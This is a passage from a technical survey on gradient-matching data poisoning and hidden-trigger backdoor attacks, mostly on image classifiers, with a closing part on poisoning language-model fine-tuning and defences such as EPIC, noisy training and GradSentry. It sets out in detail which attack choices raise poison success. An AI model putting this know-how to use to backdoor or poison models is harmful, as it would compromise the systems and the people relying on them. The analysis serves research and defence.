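Alignment is also less closely linked to attack success than it appears from the three curves. The success rates are averages over many runs of each recipe, and they vary a lot between class pairs. With four retrainings the attack exceeded 95% in most trials, so an average of 85% means that it did badly in a few. Souri and colleagues suggest that this happens because some classes contain objects large enough to dominate the image even with the patch on it. A curve for each class pair would show whether alignment is lower where the attack does badly.

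Higher alignment could also be partly a result of the attack's success. Once a victim has learned the backdoor, its loss on most patched images is close to zero, and the few it still doesn't classify as the target class dominate the adversarial gradient. Late in training, the cosine therefore reflects different images in successful and failed attacks. Alignment in the early epochs, before the victim has learned to respond to the patch, would be better evidence that alignment helps the attack succeed.

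### Separating retraining from selection

The second and third curves differ in two techniques. Souri and colleagues tested the techniques separately but report only success rates for those tests. All four versions below place the patch at random positions, which alone had raised the basic attack's success rate from 19.25% to 33.95%.

| Images to poison | No retraining | Four retrainings |
|---|---|---|
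| Chosen at random | 33.95% | 59.42% |
| Longest gradients | 63.49% | 85.27% |

Retraining adds 25 percentage points without selection and 22 with it. Selection adds 30 points without retraining and 26 with it. The standard errors are 4.6 to 6.1 points, so the two techniques are about equally useful and seem to work largely independently.

Retraining and selection may not work in the same way. Retraining changes the weights at which the attacker matches gradient directions, so it should act mainly through alignment. Selection favours examples with large gradients, which can help the poisons outweigh the clean examples even if the cosine stays the same. If so, poisons made with selection alone would have an alignment curve close to that of the basic poisons, even though they succeed almost twice as often. Without curves for the two intermediate recipes, we can't tell how much of the gap in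 alignment comes from retraining.

More retrainings of the surrogate raised attack success, but going from four to eight added little. With selection in place, success was 63.49% without retraining, 70.66% after two retrainings, 85.27% after four and 86.48% after eight. The standard errors are around six points, so the gain from none to two could be noise, but the gain from none to four probably is not. On ImageNet, two retrainings raised success from 22% to 44% at a budget of 0.05%.

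Some of the benefit of retraining could come from averaging out the quirks of one network rather than from following the victim. Four clean ResNet-18 surrogates without retraining reached 74.81%, a gain about half as large as the one retraining gave a single surrogate. Two clean surrogates reached only 64.70%, hardly better than one. Four surrogates with four retrainings reached 88.45%, so retraining still helped when the attacker used multiple surrogates, but the extra surrogates added little once the attacker retrained.

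Retraining may help more on architectures other than ResNet-18. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) reran the attack with a single surrogate and no retraining. When the surrogate and victim had the same architecture, the attack succeeded 57.42% of the time on ResNet-18, in line with the original result, but only 15% on MobileNet-V2 and 25.25% on VGG11. With four retrainings, Souri and colleagues had reached 72.92% and 75.15% on those two networks. The gap is large, but the two groups' victims differed. The ResNet-18s in *Silent Killer* were about 84% accurate on clean images, compared with 92% in the original experiments.

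The poisons' class also matters. When the attacker could draw poisons from all classes, the same 1% budget gave 41.90%, and a 3% budget gave 66.51%. This fits the multi-class formula from the worked example, where images that already have the adversarial label push towards it more reliably than images of unrelated classes.

### When the victim has another architecture

Retraining the surrogate approximates the training of a victim with the same architecture. The next table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning budget, with victims in the columns. The attacker retrained each single surrogate four times and did not retrain the ensembles.

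| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, same architecture as the victim | 85.27% | 72.92% | 75.15% |
| One ResNet-18 | – | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| Ensemble of the other two architectures | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Ensemble of six, including the victim's | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

Poisons from a ResNet-18 reached 29.10% on MobileNet-V2, compared with 72.92% for matching surrogates, and the gap on VGG11 was about as large. Ensembles of the other two architectures did better than the single ResNet-18 on both victims, even without retraining. Using different surrogate architectures therefore seems to help transfer more than retraining a single one, although the ensembles also contained more networks.

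Souri and colleagues report transfer from a single surrogate only with four retrainings, so their results cannot show whether retraining helps or harms transfer. Chen and colleagues made the one direct comparison, on the 2020 benchmark of single target images, with a perturbation bound of 8. With their combined loss and one ResNet-18 surrogate, adding retraining lowered success from 52% to 38% on ResNet-18, from 42% to 27% on MobileNet-V2 and from 20% to 6% on VGG11. VGG11 lost the most in relative terms, as we would expect if each retraining tied the poisons more closely to the surrogate's architecture.

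That can't be the whole explanation, since retraining also hurt on ResNet-18 itself. Chen and colleagues don't explain the result. When their target was a car seen from many angles, with a bound of 16, more retraining helped, as it did for hidden triggers. One possible explanation, apparently untested, is that a single target is a special case. A surrogate that has trained on successful poisons already gives that target the adversarial label, so the target's adversarial gradient is very short, and a loss that also matches length would push the poisons towards short gradients. Ten views of a car, or a whole patched class, would usually include some images that the surrogate still classifies correctly.

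### Transfer in the opposite direction

The car poisons of Chen and colleagues transferred better from VGG11 to ResNet-18 (80%) than from ResNet-18 to VGG11 (17%). Souri and colleagues report transfer from a single surrogate only for ResNet-18, so we cannot tell from their results whether hidden-trigger poisons follow the same pattern.

Something similar happens without poisoning. *TREND* (2020) found that images altered to fool finished VGG networks transferred to ResNets better than the reverse. Those attacks don't affect the victim's training, so the asymmetry probably has to do with what the altered images contain. Changes crafted on a VGG may rely more on features that both kinds of network use than changes crafted on a ResNet do. For poisons, this would show up as higher poison–target alignment on the victim in one direction of transfer than in the other.

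However, the asymmetry between the two architectures is not fixed. Huang and colleagues had found the reverse with ResNet-20 and VGG13. Lederer and colleagues found almost no asymmetry between ResNet-18 and VGG11 (81.60% from ResNet-18 to VGG11 and 76.97% the other way), but a very large one between ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 (90.92% in one direction and 32.44% in the other).

Their attack relies less on gradient matching. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, optimised on the surrogate to push the source class towards the adversarial label. Adding this pattern to the poisons without matching succeeded between 82% and 96% of the time on the three architectures. Matching raised the average by about five points. High transfer rates for this attack are therefore mostly evidence that the trigger transfers, and provide little evidence about gradient alignment.

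Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, later strengthened the match on the surrogate and tested which victims this made easier to poison. They used an image generator to produce new pictures of the adversarial class, steering it slightly towards a low matching loss. They then altered these pictures in the usual way and kept the ones with the lowest loss on a ResNet-18 surrogate. The table compares their poisons with the original attack at a budget of only 50 images.

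| Victim | Original attack | Generated and filtered poisons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 29.11% | 47.71% |
| ResNet-34 | 15.74% | 39.64% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 9.20% | 13.24% |
| VGG11 | 11.20% | 12.62% |

The new poisons were much stronger on both ResNets but barely stronger on the other two networks. Each figure averages ten runs, so the small gains on MobileNet-V2 and VGG11 could be chance. The method changes the images as well as their matching loss, and there are no cosines for the victims. Still, we would expect this pattern if a closer match on a ResNet-18 carried over to a deeper ResNet but hardly at all to other designs.

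Matching on six surrogates, two of each architecture, raised success on VGG11 from 12.62% to 19.30% but cut it on ResNet-18 from 47.71% to 24.16%. A similar ensemble worked well on all three architectures at a 1% budget, so 50 images may be too few to match all three at once.

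## Does a close match on the surrogate predict success on the victim?

Before the victim trains, the matching loss on the surrogate is the attacker's main clue to whether an attack will work. It is useful for comparing several sets of poisons for one target if the victim trains under the conditions the attacker assumed, but it can mislead if those conditions differ. No published study seems to have tested whether the loss predicts which targets are easy or hard to attack, although success varies widely between targets.

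### Comparing poisons for the same target

The best evidence that a close match on the surrogate predicts success on the victim comes from restarts. Geiping and colleagues craft the poisons eight times and keep the set with the lowest matching loss. Every run uses the same target, adversarial label, images and surrogate, so the sets differ only in the changes to the pixels. More restarts raised the success rate on the victim, which would not happen if the matching loss were unrelated to success there. But Geiping and colleagues do not report the matching losses of the rejected sets, so it is unclear how much lower the loss had to be to make a difference.

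They also changed one part of the method at a time. Each row below uses the same ten targets, eight newly initialised ResNet-18 victims per target, a 1% budget and a perturbation bound of 16.

| Version of the attack | Success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.25% | 6.14 |
| 50 crafting steps instead of 250 | 40.00% | 10.87 |
| Squared distance instead of cosine | 61.25% | 9.75 |
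| Carlini–Wagner loss on the target | 77.50% | 9.32 |
| No augmentation while crafting | 32.50% | 12.27 |
| Eight surrogates, no augmentation while crafting | 78.75% | 11.77 |

Stopping the crafting after 50 steps instead of 250 lowered success by more than half. We would expect this if a closer match on the surrogate helps on the victim, since later steps mainly reduce the matching loss. The evidence is indirect because the comparison does not include the matching loss at either step count. Longer crafting also lets the attacker push more pixels to the limit of the perturbation bound, which could strengthen the poisons in other ways.

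The Carlini–Wagner loss compares the score of the adversarial label with the highest score among the other labels. It had helped in the two-step method of Huang and colleagues but did not help here. The drop to 77.5% is small enough to be chance. Changing the loss on the target also changes the adversarial gradient, so a matching loss of 0.3 under one target loss is not equivalent to 0.3 under the other.

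### Matches that depend on the victim's training

The fifth row is the clearest case of a match that fails on the victim, since poisons crafted in the same way always worked on victims that trained on unaltered images. With the settings Geiping and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a victim that crops and flips can train on 162 versions of each image (81 crop positions, each flipped or not), but the attacker had matched the gradient of only one of them.

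An attacker who used matching loss to choose between crafting with and without augmentation would probably choose wrong. It is easier to match a gradient with fixed images than with images that shift at every step, so the poisons crafted without augmentation probably had the lower matching loss, even though they did much worse against a victim that augments.

Crafting the poisons on eight surrogates without augmentation recovered most of the lost success. The published table lists the victims in this row as trained without augmentation, probably by mistake, because a single surrogate reached 100% against such victims and the caption presents augmentation as a substitute for the eight surrogates. If the victims were trained with augmentation, matching on several networks must have made the poisons less dependent on exact pixel positions.

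Chen and colleagues tested all four combinations in their experiments with cars photographed from many angles:

| Attacker augments | Victim augments | Cosine loss | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 82.40% | 87.29% |
| Yes | No | 12.14% | 29.13% |
| No | Yes | 38.76% | 66.09% |
| No | No | 39.26% | 81.17% |

The second row is surprising, since the unaltered image is one of the versions that an augmenting attacker matches. A victim without augmentation may memorise the poisons early, leaving gradients that point in the right direction but are too short to move the weights much. This would be consistent with the squared distance holding up better, since it takes length into account, but nobody has measured the gradients on these victims. Chen and colleagues advise attackers who do not know the victim's settings to craft without augmentation, because the result then depends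 less on what the victim does.

In the last row, neither the attacker nor the victim augments, yet the cosine loss reaches only 39%, compared with 100% for Geiping and colleagues. The difference may arise because the test used views of the car that the attacker did not have. A match can therefore be too specific to the target photographs, as well as to the surrogate or the pixels of the poisons.

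Other differences between the surrogate's training and the victim's seem to matter less. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues removed a random part of the victim's training data, poisons included. The attack succeeded in all five runs with half the data removed and in three of five with 70% removed. When the surrogate had also trained on its own random subset, the attack succeeded in four of five runs and three of five, respectively. Chen and colleagues crafted poisons for the full ImageNet on a surrogate trained for 60 epochs, and the victim trained on them for 120 epochs gave the adversarial label to 99.21% of the test photographs. They conclude that different training settings do not matter once the surrogate has converged. Their own results on augmentation contradict this as a general rule, and the ImageNet result comes from a single trial.

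Even when the victim trains as the attacker expects, a match at one set of weights does not determine where training will end. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) shows this with linear regression on two-dimensional data. Gradient matching led to different final parameters for every budget, while the paper's own method, which makes the total training gradient zero at the intended parameters, reached them at every budget. An attacker might learn more from the matching loss at several nearby sets of weights than from its value at one. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* optimises the poisons for the worst case among nearby weights, but it does not test whether the worst-case loss predicts which attacks will succeed.

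### What the cosine leaves out

Even if the cosine is the same on the victim as on the surrogate, it can be a poor predictor of success, because the poisons' push also depends on the length of their gradient. Suppose one set of poisons has a cosine of 0.8 and a gradient of length 2, and another has a cosine of 0.5 and a gradient of length 4. The second set has the worse matching loss, but its push is 25% stronger.

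Chen and colleagues prove a related result about two sets of poisons whose gradients have the same positive cosine with the target's gradient. The first set's gradient is shorter than the length of the target's gradient times that cosine. If the second set's gradient is closer to the target's in squared distance, it must be longer than the first's, and a training step on the second set lowers the adversarial loss further. This also holds for other images whose adversarial gradients are close enough to the target's, such as other views of the same car. The proof uses a linear approximation, so it covers only short steps.

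They argue that this matters especially for clean-label poisons. The poisons start as correctly labelled images, which a trained network usually gets right, so their gradients are short. The target's gradient is long because its label is wrong. The attacker can minimize a cosine loss without closing that gap. Chen and colleagues therefore tried two combined losses, one that adds a rescaled distance to the cosine loss and one that multiplies the cosine loss by the squared distance. The success rates below are for victims with the same architecture as the surrogate.

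| Victim | Cosine | Squared distance | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 30.38% | 75.43% | 82.30% | 76.48% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 75.15% | 77.30% | 80.18% | 84.44% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.40% | 87.29% | 88.85% | 90.13% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 67.03% | 68.09% | 73.69% | 81.87% |
| ResNet-18, 100 ImageNet classes | 48.41% | 16.53% | 45.13% | 56.16% |

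The squared distance was far better than the cosine on the small network, slightly better on the three larger CIFAR-10 networks and much worse on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues also plotted both quantities during crafting and found that the product matched the direction more closely, while the sum reached a lower distance. The product gave more successful attacks on four of the five victims, but the sum did better on the small network despite its poorer match in direction.

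The result on the small network fits the advantage of the squared distance on thin ResNet-18s. In those tests, the cosine loss improved as the network grew wider, while the squared distance did not. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the cosine loss can make use of the greater capacity of wide networks. Whatever the reason, an attacker cannot learn from one network what matching loss is good enough on another. The squared distance has the same problem because its scale depends on the network, and on ResNet-18 it is usually above 10,000.

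### How much depends on the target

Most of the variation in gradient-matching success does not come from the victim's random starting weights or batch order. Xu and colleagues tested 900 attacks on photographs of aeroplanes, each against eight victims. If every attack had the same 78.94% chance of succeeding against each victim, about 15% would succeed against all eight and about 1% against fewer than four. The actual figures were 58.67% and 17.44%, so some attacks are much better than others. The question is whether anyone can identify them in advance.

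Xu and colleagues tried to predict how hard a target is to poison using only clean models. Their broadest measure, ergodic prediction accuracy, is how often clean networks classify the target correctly over the whole of training. A target that the networks label correctly almost from the start should be hard to poison. When the true label is unknown, the dominant prediction score uses the networks' most common prediction instead.

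To test the first measure, they took the 50 most steadily and 50 least steadily classified images in each CIFAR-10 class and attacked every image with all nine wrong labels. Three cars illustrate the pattern:

| Share of correct predictions by clean networks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 99.88% | 22.22% |
| 67.75% | 90.28% |
| 2.75% | 98.61% |

Clean networks nearly always get the third car wrong, so some of the successes may have needed no poison. Most must have needed it, though, because the attack succeeded with nearly all of the nine wrong labels. For 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target image and adversarial label, at least one clean network gave the image that label at the end of training. Xu and colleagues removed these combinations when they compared labels, but the success rates for unsteady targets may include some of them. These combinations cannot explain the whole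 gap, which remained about as wide among the aeroplanes that clean networks classified with near certainty.

The other two measures also take the adversarial label into account. The poisoning distance is

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0 : \text{the network with weights } \theta_c-\eta\,g_{\text{adv}}(\theta_c) \text{ gives the target the label } y^{\text{adv}}\}$$

where $\theta_c$ are the weights of a clean network. Xu and colleagues find it by trying larger and smaller steps, and average it over eight networks. Despite its name, $\delta$ is a step size. The distance the weights travel is $\delta$ times the length of the adversarial gradient, so a target with a small $\delta$ and a long gradient may be further from the adversarial label than one with a larger $\delta$.

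The last measure is the lower bound on the budget at the weights reached by that step, which follows from the requirement that the clean and poison gradients cancel. Write $g_c$ for the average clean gradient, $g_p$ for the average poison gradient and $r$ for the number of poisons per clean image, so that $g_c + r\,g_p = 0$. Taking the inner product with the weights $\theta_p$ gives

$$\langle\theta_p,g_c\rangle=-r\,\langle\theta_p,g_p\rangle\;\le\;r\,C$$

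For a linear classifier, no image can contribute more than $C$, a constant that depends only on the number of classes. The attacker therefore needs at least $\langle\theta_p,g_c\rangle/C$ poisons per clean image. Xu and colleagues use a more general form for neural networks.

For each true class, they compared the easiest adversarial label to induce with the hardest, which should have the larger poisoning distance and the larger budget bound. Each measure ranked the two labels correctly for eight of the ten classes, which would happen about 5% of the time by guessing. Both were wrong for horses, although the success rates for the two labels were well apart, at 69% and 87%. The poisoning distance was also wrong for cats, and the budget bound for dogs, but nearly every attack on those classes succeeded. The values for individual images overlap heavily, so the measures are more useful for predicting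 averages than the outcome of a single attack.

When Xu and colleagues ranked images with similar prediction accuracy, the two label-specific measures separated easy from hard targets better than prediction accuracy did. Once a clean network is available, the measures are also much faster to compute, taking about 1.3 seconds for all nine distances and 30 seconds for all nine bounds.

### Is it the target or the match?

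The gap between steady and unsteady targets suggests that much of the variation in success comes from the target itself, however well the attacker matches the gradient. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues froze a pretrained network and retrained only its final layer. They used two attacks that make a poison's internal representation resemble the target's, and kept only targets that every clean network classified correctly by the end of training. Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons in the network's feature space, succeeded 49.8% of the time on steady targets and 94.7% on unsteady ones. The feature-collision attack of Shafahi and colleagues succeeded 1.2% of the time on steady targets and 28.4% on unsteady ones.

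The same kind of target is therefore hard for attacks that never compute a matching loss. Alignment could still play a role, since Yang and colleagues point out that bringing the representations of the poisons and the target together also brings their gradients together.

Budget experiments also suggest that some targets are inherently harder to poison. With ten steady targets, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased success only from 63.8% to 72.5%. With ten unsteady ones, a budget of 0.1% was enough for 70%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is largely intrinsic to the target. But if steady targets were hard to poison only because clean images outweighed the poisons, five times as many poisons should have helped more. Alignment may still be the problem for some of these targets, because adding poisons would do little if they match the adversarial gradient on the surrogate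 but not on the victim.

Attack success also varies widely among targets with similar prediction accuracy. Xu and colleagues tried to make networks classify aeroplane images as "bird", using images that clean networks had labelled correctly almost throughout training. The success rates averaged 47%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, prediction accuracy and the dominant prediction score were both much less predictive of success.

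The matching loss could explain the remaining differences, but Xu and colleagues do not report it. It may also be linked to the target's difficulty. A steady target may be hard because small changes to images of another class cannot reproduce its adversarial gradient, in which case the matching loss would be high.

The poisoning distance helps to separate the difficulty of a target from the quality of the match, because it assumes a perfect match. It measures how far the weights must move along the adversarial gradient, while the matching loss measures how far the poisons' gradient deviates from that direction. Suppose the weights must move 0.2 units for one target and 0.8 for another, and the poisons' cosine similarities with the adversarial gradient are 0.3 and 0.6. If the directions stayed constant, the poisons would have to move the weights 0.67 units for the first target and 1.33 for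 the second. The first attack would be easier, although its cosine similarity is half as large.

### Testing prediction attack by attack

We still lack a study that compares each attack's matching loss with the gradient alignment on its victims and with its success. In the closest precedents, Demontis and colleagues used a different cosine on 64 surrogate–victim pairs, and Souri and colleagues had only three training runs, which are too few for a correlation.

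Researchers could repeat the 900 aeroplane attacks, record the final matching loss of each, and measure alignment on the victims after every epoch, as in the proposed rerun of the 2020 benchmark. The measurements would add only about 1% to the training compute. The early epochs would be the most informative, because a successful attack changes the adversarial gradient later in training.

The matching loss from crafting is probably too optimistic, since the attacker optimised the poisons on the surrogate itself. A fairer measure would be the matching loss on a second clean network not used in crafting, averaged over many random crops and flips. If the poisons have overfitted to the surrogate, this second loss should predict the victim's alignment better. An attacker could use it too, since it requires only one more clean network.

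Saving all eight restarts, rather than only the best, would allow a test within each target. The target's difficulty would then be the same for every set of poisons, so differences between targets could not explain any relationship between matching loss and success. Comparing across targets would need more care, because the 900 attacks involve only 100 images and attacks on the same image are not independent. With 100 independent targets, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the study could easily miss a weak one. Success rates are also too coarse, because more than half the attacks tie at eight out of eight. Measuring the victim's final adversarial loss, or using a smaller budget, would separate them better.

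The analysis would then have to include the clean-model measures. If the matching loss predicted success among targets with similar prediction accuracy and poisoning distance, differences in the match would matter beyond the target's difficulty. If it did not, target difficulty would be the better explanation. Alignment on the victim might also predict success even if the surrogate's matching loss does not predict that alignment. Alignment could then still be the reason that attacks work, but the attacker could not tell in advance how well the gradients would align on the victim.

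## Disrupting alignment while the victim trains

If gradient-matching poisons work because of alignment during training, disrupting that alignment should stop them. Some defences disrupt it by dropping training examples with unusual gradients, and others by shortening every gradient and adding random noise. Both approaches cut attack success sharply, but neither changes only the direction of the poison gradient, so the results fit the alignment explanation but don't rule out others.

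### Dropping isolated examples

Yang and colleagues built a defence, EPIC, on their finding that 40 of 500 poisons can be enough for an attack to succeed on a network trained from scratch. They explain that the loss changes sharply near some images, so small pixel changes can move the gradient most of the way to the target's. Near other images the loss is smooth, and small pixel changes move the gradient only part of the way. These poisons are ineffective and stay in large clusters with similar gradients. The effective poisons start from different images and approach the target's gradient along different paths, so they end up isolated. When the victim retrains only its last layer, the attacker has to match a gradient with far fewer entries, and about 90% of the poisons are effective.

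EPIC lets the victim train normally for 10 to 30 epochs. It then picks representative examples from each class, called medoids, so that every image in the class has a gradient close to that of some medoid. The medoids make up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. EPIC assigns each image to its nearest medoid and drops any medoid that has no other image assigned to it. It repeats this every two epochs in a 40-epoch run and every ten epochs in a 200-epoch run.

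| Attack and victim | Success without EPIC | Success with EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | Accuracy with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, bound 8, ResNet-18, 200 epochs | 45% | 1% | 94.95% | 90.26% |
| Gradient matching, bound 16, ResNet-18, 40 epochs | 90% | 0% | 92.01% | 89.07% |
| Hidden trigger, bound 16, ResNet-18 | 78.54% | 11.55% | 94.42% | 88.28% |
| Bullseye Polytope, ResNet-18, last layer only | 86% | 1% | 94.69% | 94.80% |
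| Bullseye Polytope, VGG, Tiny ImageNet | 40% | 0% | 61.80% | 57.50% |

The second row uses 20% medoids. With 10%, the attack succeeded 10% of the time and accuracy was 91.15%. The only victim that was not a ResNet-18 was attacked with Bullseye Polytope, so the table has no results for gradient matching on other architectures.

Yang and colleagues also tried dropping the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence. This removed more clean images and missed many effective poisons, which is some evidence that EPIC does more than discard examples with large gradients.

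But to save time, EPIC compares gradients of the loss with respect to the last layer's input, rather than the parameter gradients that the attacker matched. For a standard classifier, the gradient EPIC uses depends on the image only through the predicted probabilities. EPIC therefore can't distinguish two Labrador photographs with the same predictions, even if they activate completely different features and have very different parameter gradients. The examples it treats as "isolated" are those with unusual predictions for their class. An effective poison may well have such predictions, but EPIC's success is only indirect evidence about poison–target alignment.

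*SAGE* later tested EPIC on 20 gradient-matching attacks at each of three perturbation bounds. Attack success fell from 75–100% to 5–10%, but EPIC discarded about 40% of the training set and removed fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons, whereas dropping the same number of images at random would have removed about 200. At a bound of 8, the share of poisons in the remaining data rose from 1% to about 1.4%. The attack could still fail if EPIC dropped nearly all the effective poisons, but *SAGE* does not identify which poisons were effective.

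Differences in how the victims were trained may be another reason for the drop. In the same experiment, a defence that removed only 205 images, 19 of them poisons, also cut success from 75% to 10%, and accuracy fell by five percentage points. Removing 0.4% of the data should not lower accuracy that much, so the victims trained on cleaned data probably differed from the undefended ones in some other way. On Tiny ImageNet, EPIC left the success of Bullseye Polytope at 30%, whereas Yang and colleagues had seen it fall to zero.

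De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, tested EPIC on a pretrained network whose last layer they retrained on only 500 images. EPIC stopped every attack, including gradient matching, but accuracy fell from 89% to between 70% and 74% with 10% or 20% medoids. With 30% medoids it fell as low as 16%, which is too low for a meaningful test of the attack. De Gaspari and colleagues attribute the difference from the original results to the size of the retraining set, since Yang and colleagues had used all of CIFAR-10.

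### How clipping and noise change poison gradients

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong and colleagues proposed a defence that does not require identifying the poisoned examples. They first measured how poison gradients differ from clean ones, using small images of clothing. Their cosine similarity is between the poison and clean gradients, so it does not measure poison–target alignment.

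In one test they overlaid coats on 100 pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". The poison gradients had larger norms than the clean ones and a negative cosine similarity with them. The difference in norm was greater when they retrained a finished network, because it already fitted the clean images and so their gradients were small. In another test they pasted a white square onto 1% of the images and labelled them "coat". Those gradients also started out large, but by the end of retraining both the norm ratio and the cosine similarity were close to zero. Gradient-matching poisons are much subtler than either kind, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

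The defence itself is differentially private gradient descent, a training method designed to stop models from revealing individual training examples. For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_i$, it uses

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\,\|g_i\|/C)}+n\right)$$

The division clips the gradients, shortening any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$, and $n$ is random Gaussian noise. Clipping doesn't change the direction of any example's gradient, but it can reverse the direction in which the batch pushes the target. In the earlier invented example, with a 1% budget, a poison gradient of length 5 and a clean gradient of length 0.5, the total push towards the adversarial label was +0.0051. If clipping shortens the average poison gradient to 1 and leaves the clean one unchanged, the push becomes −0.0069, and the attack fails even though the poison–target alignment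 is still 0.3.

Clipping worked well on simple models against a single poison made with the method of Shafahi and colleagues. For logistic regression on shopping records, it cut the attack's success rate from 46.58% to 9.33%. On a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it cut the rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost almost half its accuracy. Adding noise protected that network about as well, with a relative accuracy loss of 15%.

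Hong and colleagues compared the poison and clean gradients for one target that the attack hit under ordinary retraining but missed under clipping and noise. Averaged over 50 epochs, the poison gradient was 7.46 times as long as the clean one under ordinary retraining and 1.14 times as long with clipping and noise. The cosine between them varied much less under the defence, with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.073. Noise alone could produce both changes if the measured gradients already included it, since high-dimensional random vectors have similar lengths and a cosine near zero.

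Clipping was much less useful against several poisons. On the shopping records, the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping level, although at the strictest level the attacker needed 5.4 poisons on average instead of 1.1. Each poison's gradient was short, but their sum was long enough for the attack to work. Strong noise cut the success rate to 7.14%, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy. Gradient matching uses hundreds of poisons, so this result is probably more relevant to it than the result for a single poison.

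Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that noise works by disturbing the poison gradients. Hong and colleagues trained a model with clipping and noise on clean data, then retrained it on the poisoned data without either. A single poison succeeded 16.67% of the time, about the same as when they used the defence only during retraining (17.81%) and below the 46.58% with no defence. Because retraining on the poisoned data used no noise, the earlier noise must have protected the model by changing the weights it had when retraining began. With several poisons, though, only noise during retraining lowered success, from 100% to 61.64%.

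### Noise against gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues tested noisy training against their own attack on ResNet-18, with a 1% budget and a perturbation bound of 16. Reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. They clipped the gradient of the whole batch rather than of each example. This doesn't change the gradient's direction or the balance between poisons and clean images, so the protection came mainly from the noise.

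Other groups found a similar cost. The gradient-matching rows below come from Yang and colleagues, and the hidden-trigger row from Souri and colleagues.

| Attack on ResNet-18 | Success, ordinary training | Success, noisy training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, bound 8, 40 epochs | 25% | 2% | 92.48% | 70.34% |
| Gradient matching, bound 8, 200 epochs | 45% | 2% | 94.95% | 80.71% |
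| Hidden trigger, bound 16 | 85.27% | 13.14% | 92.31% | 70.00% |

A victim with 70% accuracy has learned much less from all its training data, including the poisons. It still misclassifies many clean images, so their gradients stay large and can outweigh those of the poisons. Noisy training could therefore stop the attack even if it had no effect on poison–target alignment.

Noise also lowers the cosine without changing the average push towards the adversarial label. Suppose a batch gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.02 with the adversarial gradient. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight has a length of about 3.3 across the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18. This noise is almost perpendicular to the adversarial gradient, so adding it reduces the cosine to about 0.006. The average push stays the same because the noise is as likely to help the attacker as to hurt them.

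However, the possible damage from overshooting grows with the squared length of the step and is now about 12 times as large. Over many steps, the push from the poisons grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random drift grows only with the square root of that number. A low cosine in noisy training is therefore a poor guide to how much the poisons are moving the victim.

Attackers can also prepare for the defence. When Geiping and colleagues clipped the poison gradient and added fresh noise to it at every crafting step, the poisons regained some of the success they had lost to the defence. One likely reason is that noise makes the matching loss depend on the gradient's length. Noise of a fixed size lowers the cosine of a short gradient more than that of a long one, so the attacker has a reason to lengthen the poison gradient, at least up to the clipping limit.

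### Changing only the direction

A defender cannot measure poison–target alignment because they do not know the target, so recent gradient-based defences measure other properties. *GradSentry* (2026) filters the fine-tuning data of language models. For each example, it takes the gradient for the output layer, which is a matrix, and calculates how evenly the gradient's strength is spread over independent directions. The spread tends to be more even for poisoned examples than for clean ones. In tests on three question-answering datasets, the filter caught every poison, even when the attacker knew how it worked, and cut attack success to zero. On one dataset it also discarded many clean examples. No defence published by late 2026 appears to use the cosine with an adversarial gradient.

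A researcher who knows the target can do more. At each step of the victim's training, they could calculate the adversarial gradient and reflect the poison gradient across the plane perpendicular to it:

$$g_{\text{poi}}' = g_{\text{poi}} - 2\,(g_{\text{poi}}\cdot u)\,u, \qquad u=\frac{g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}$$

Reflecting the poison gradient across the hyperplane orthogonal to the adversarial gradient reverses the sign of their cosine and keeps the poison gradient's length the same. It leaves the clean gradients unchanged and removes no examples from the training set. As a control, the researcher could turn the poison gradient by the same angle without changing its cosine with the adversarial gradient. If the attack failed after the reflection but survived the control, the change in alignment would have to be the cause.

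A milder version would subtract the component along $u$ once instead of twice, so that the poisons neither raise nor lower the adversarial loss directly, at least to a first approximation. They could still move the victim to weights where the clean images push the target towards the adversarial label, and any remaining success would measure that indirect effect. Both versions would take little more compute than ordinary training, but apparently nobody has tried them on gradient-matching poisons.

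In the closest precedent, *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on malicious answers and intervened on the gradient with respect to its internal activations. They had already found a direction in activation space that separates "evil" answers from harmless ones. After one epoch, the model scored 90.0 out of 100 for evil behaviour without intervention, and 0.5 when they forced the gradient's component along that direction to push against the trait. Forcing the component the other way on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect.

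Removing the gradient's entire component along the trait direction left the score at 89.6. This did not protect the model, which evidently acquired the trait through other directions as well. Something similar could happen with poisons, so the reflection and the subtraction are both worth running.

In the language-model experiment, forcing the component to amplify the trait lowered the coherence of the model's answers from 89.4 to 31.0, and continuing either kind of forcing beyond one epoch made the model incoherent. Grant and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about the sign of the effect. A similar test on poisons would have to keep the victim's accuracy on clean images close to normal, or its result would be as hard to interpret as those from noisy training.

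## Language models: matched text and poison sets chosen by gradient

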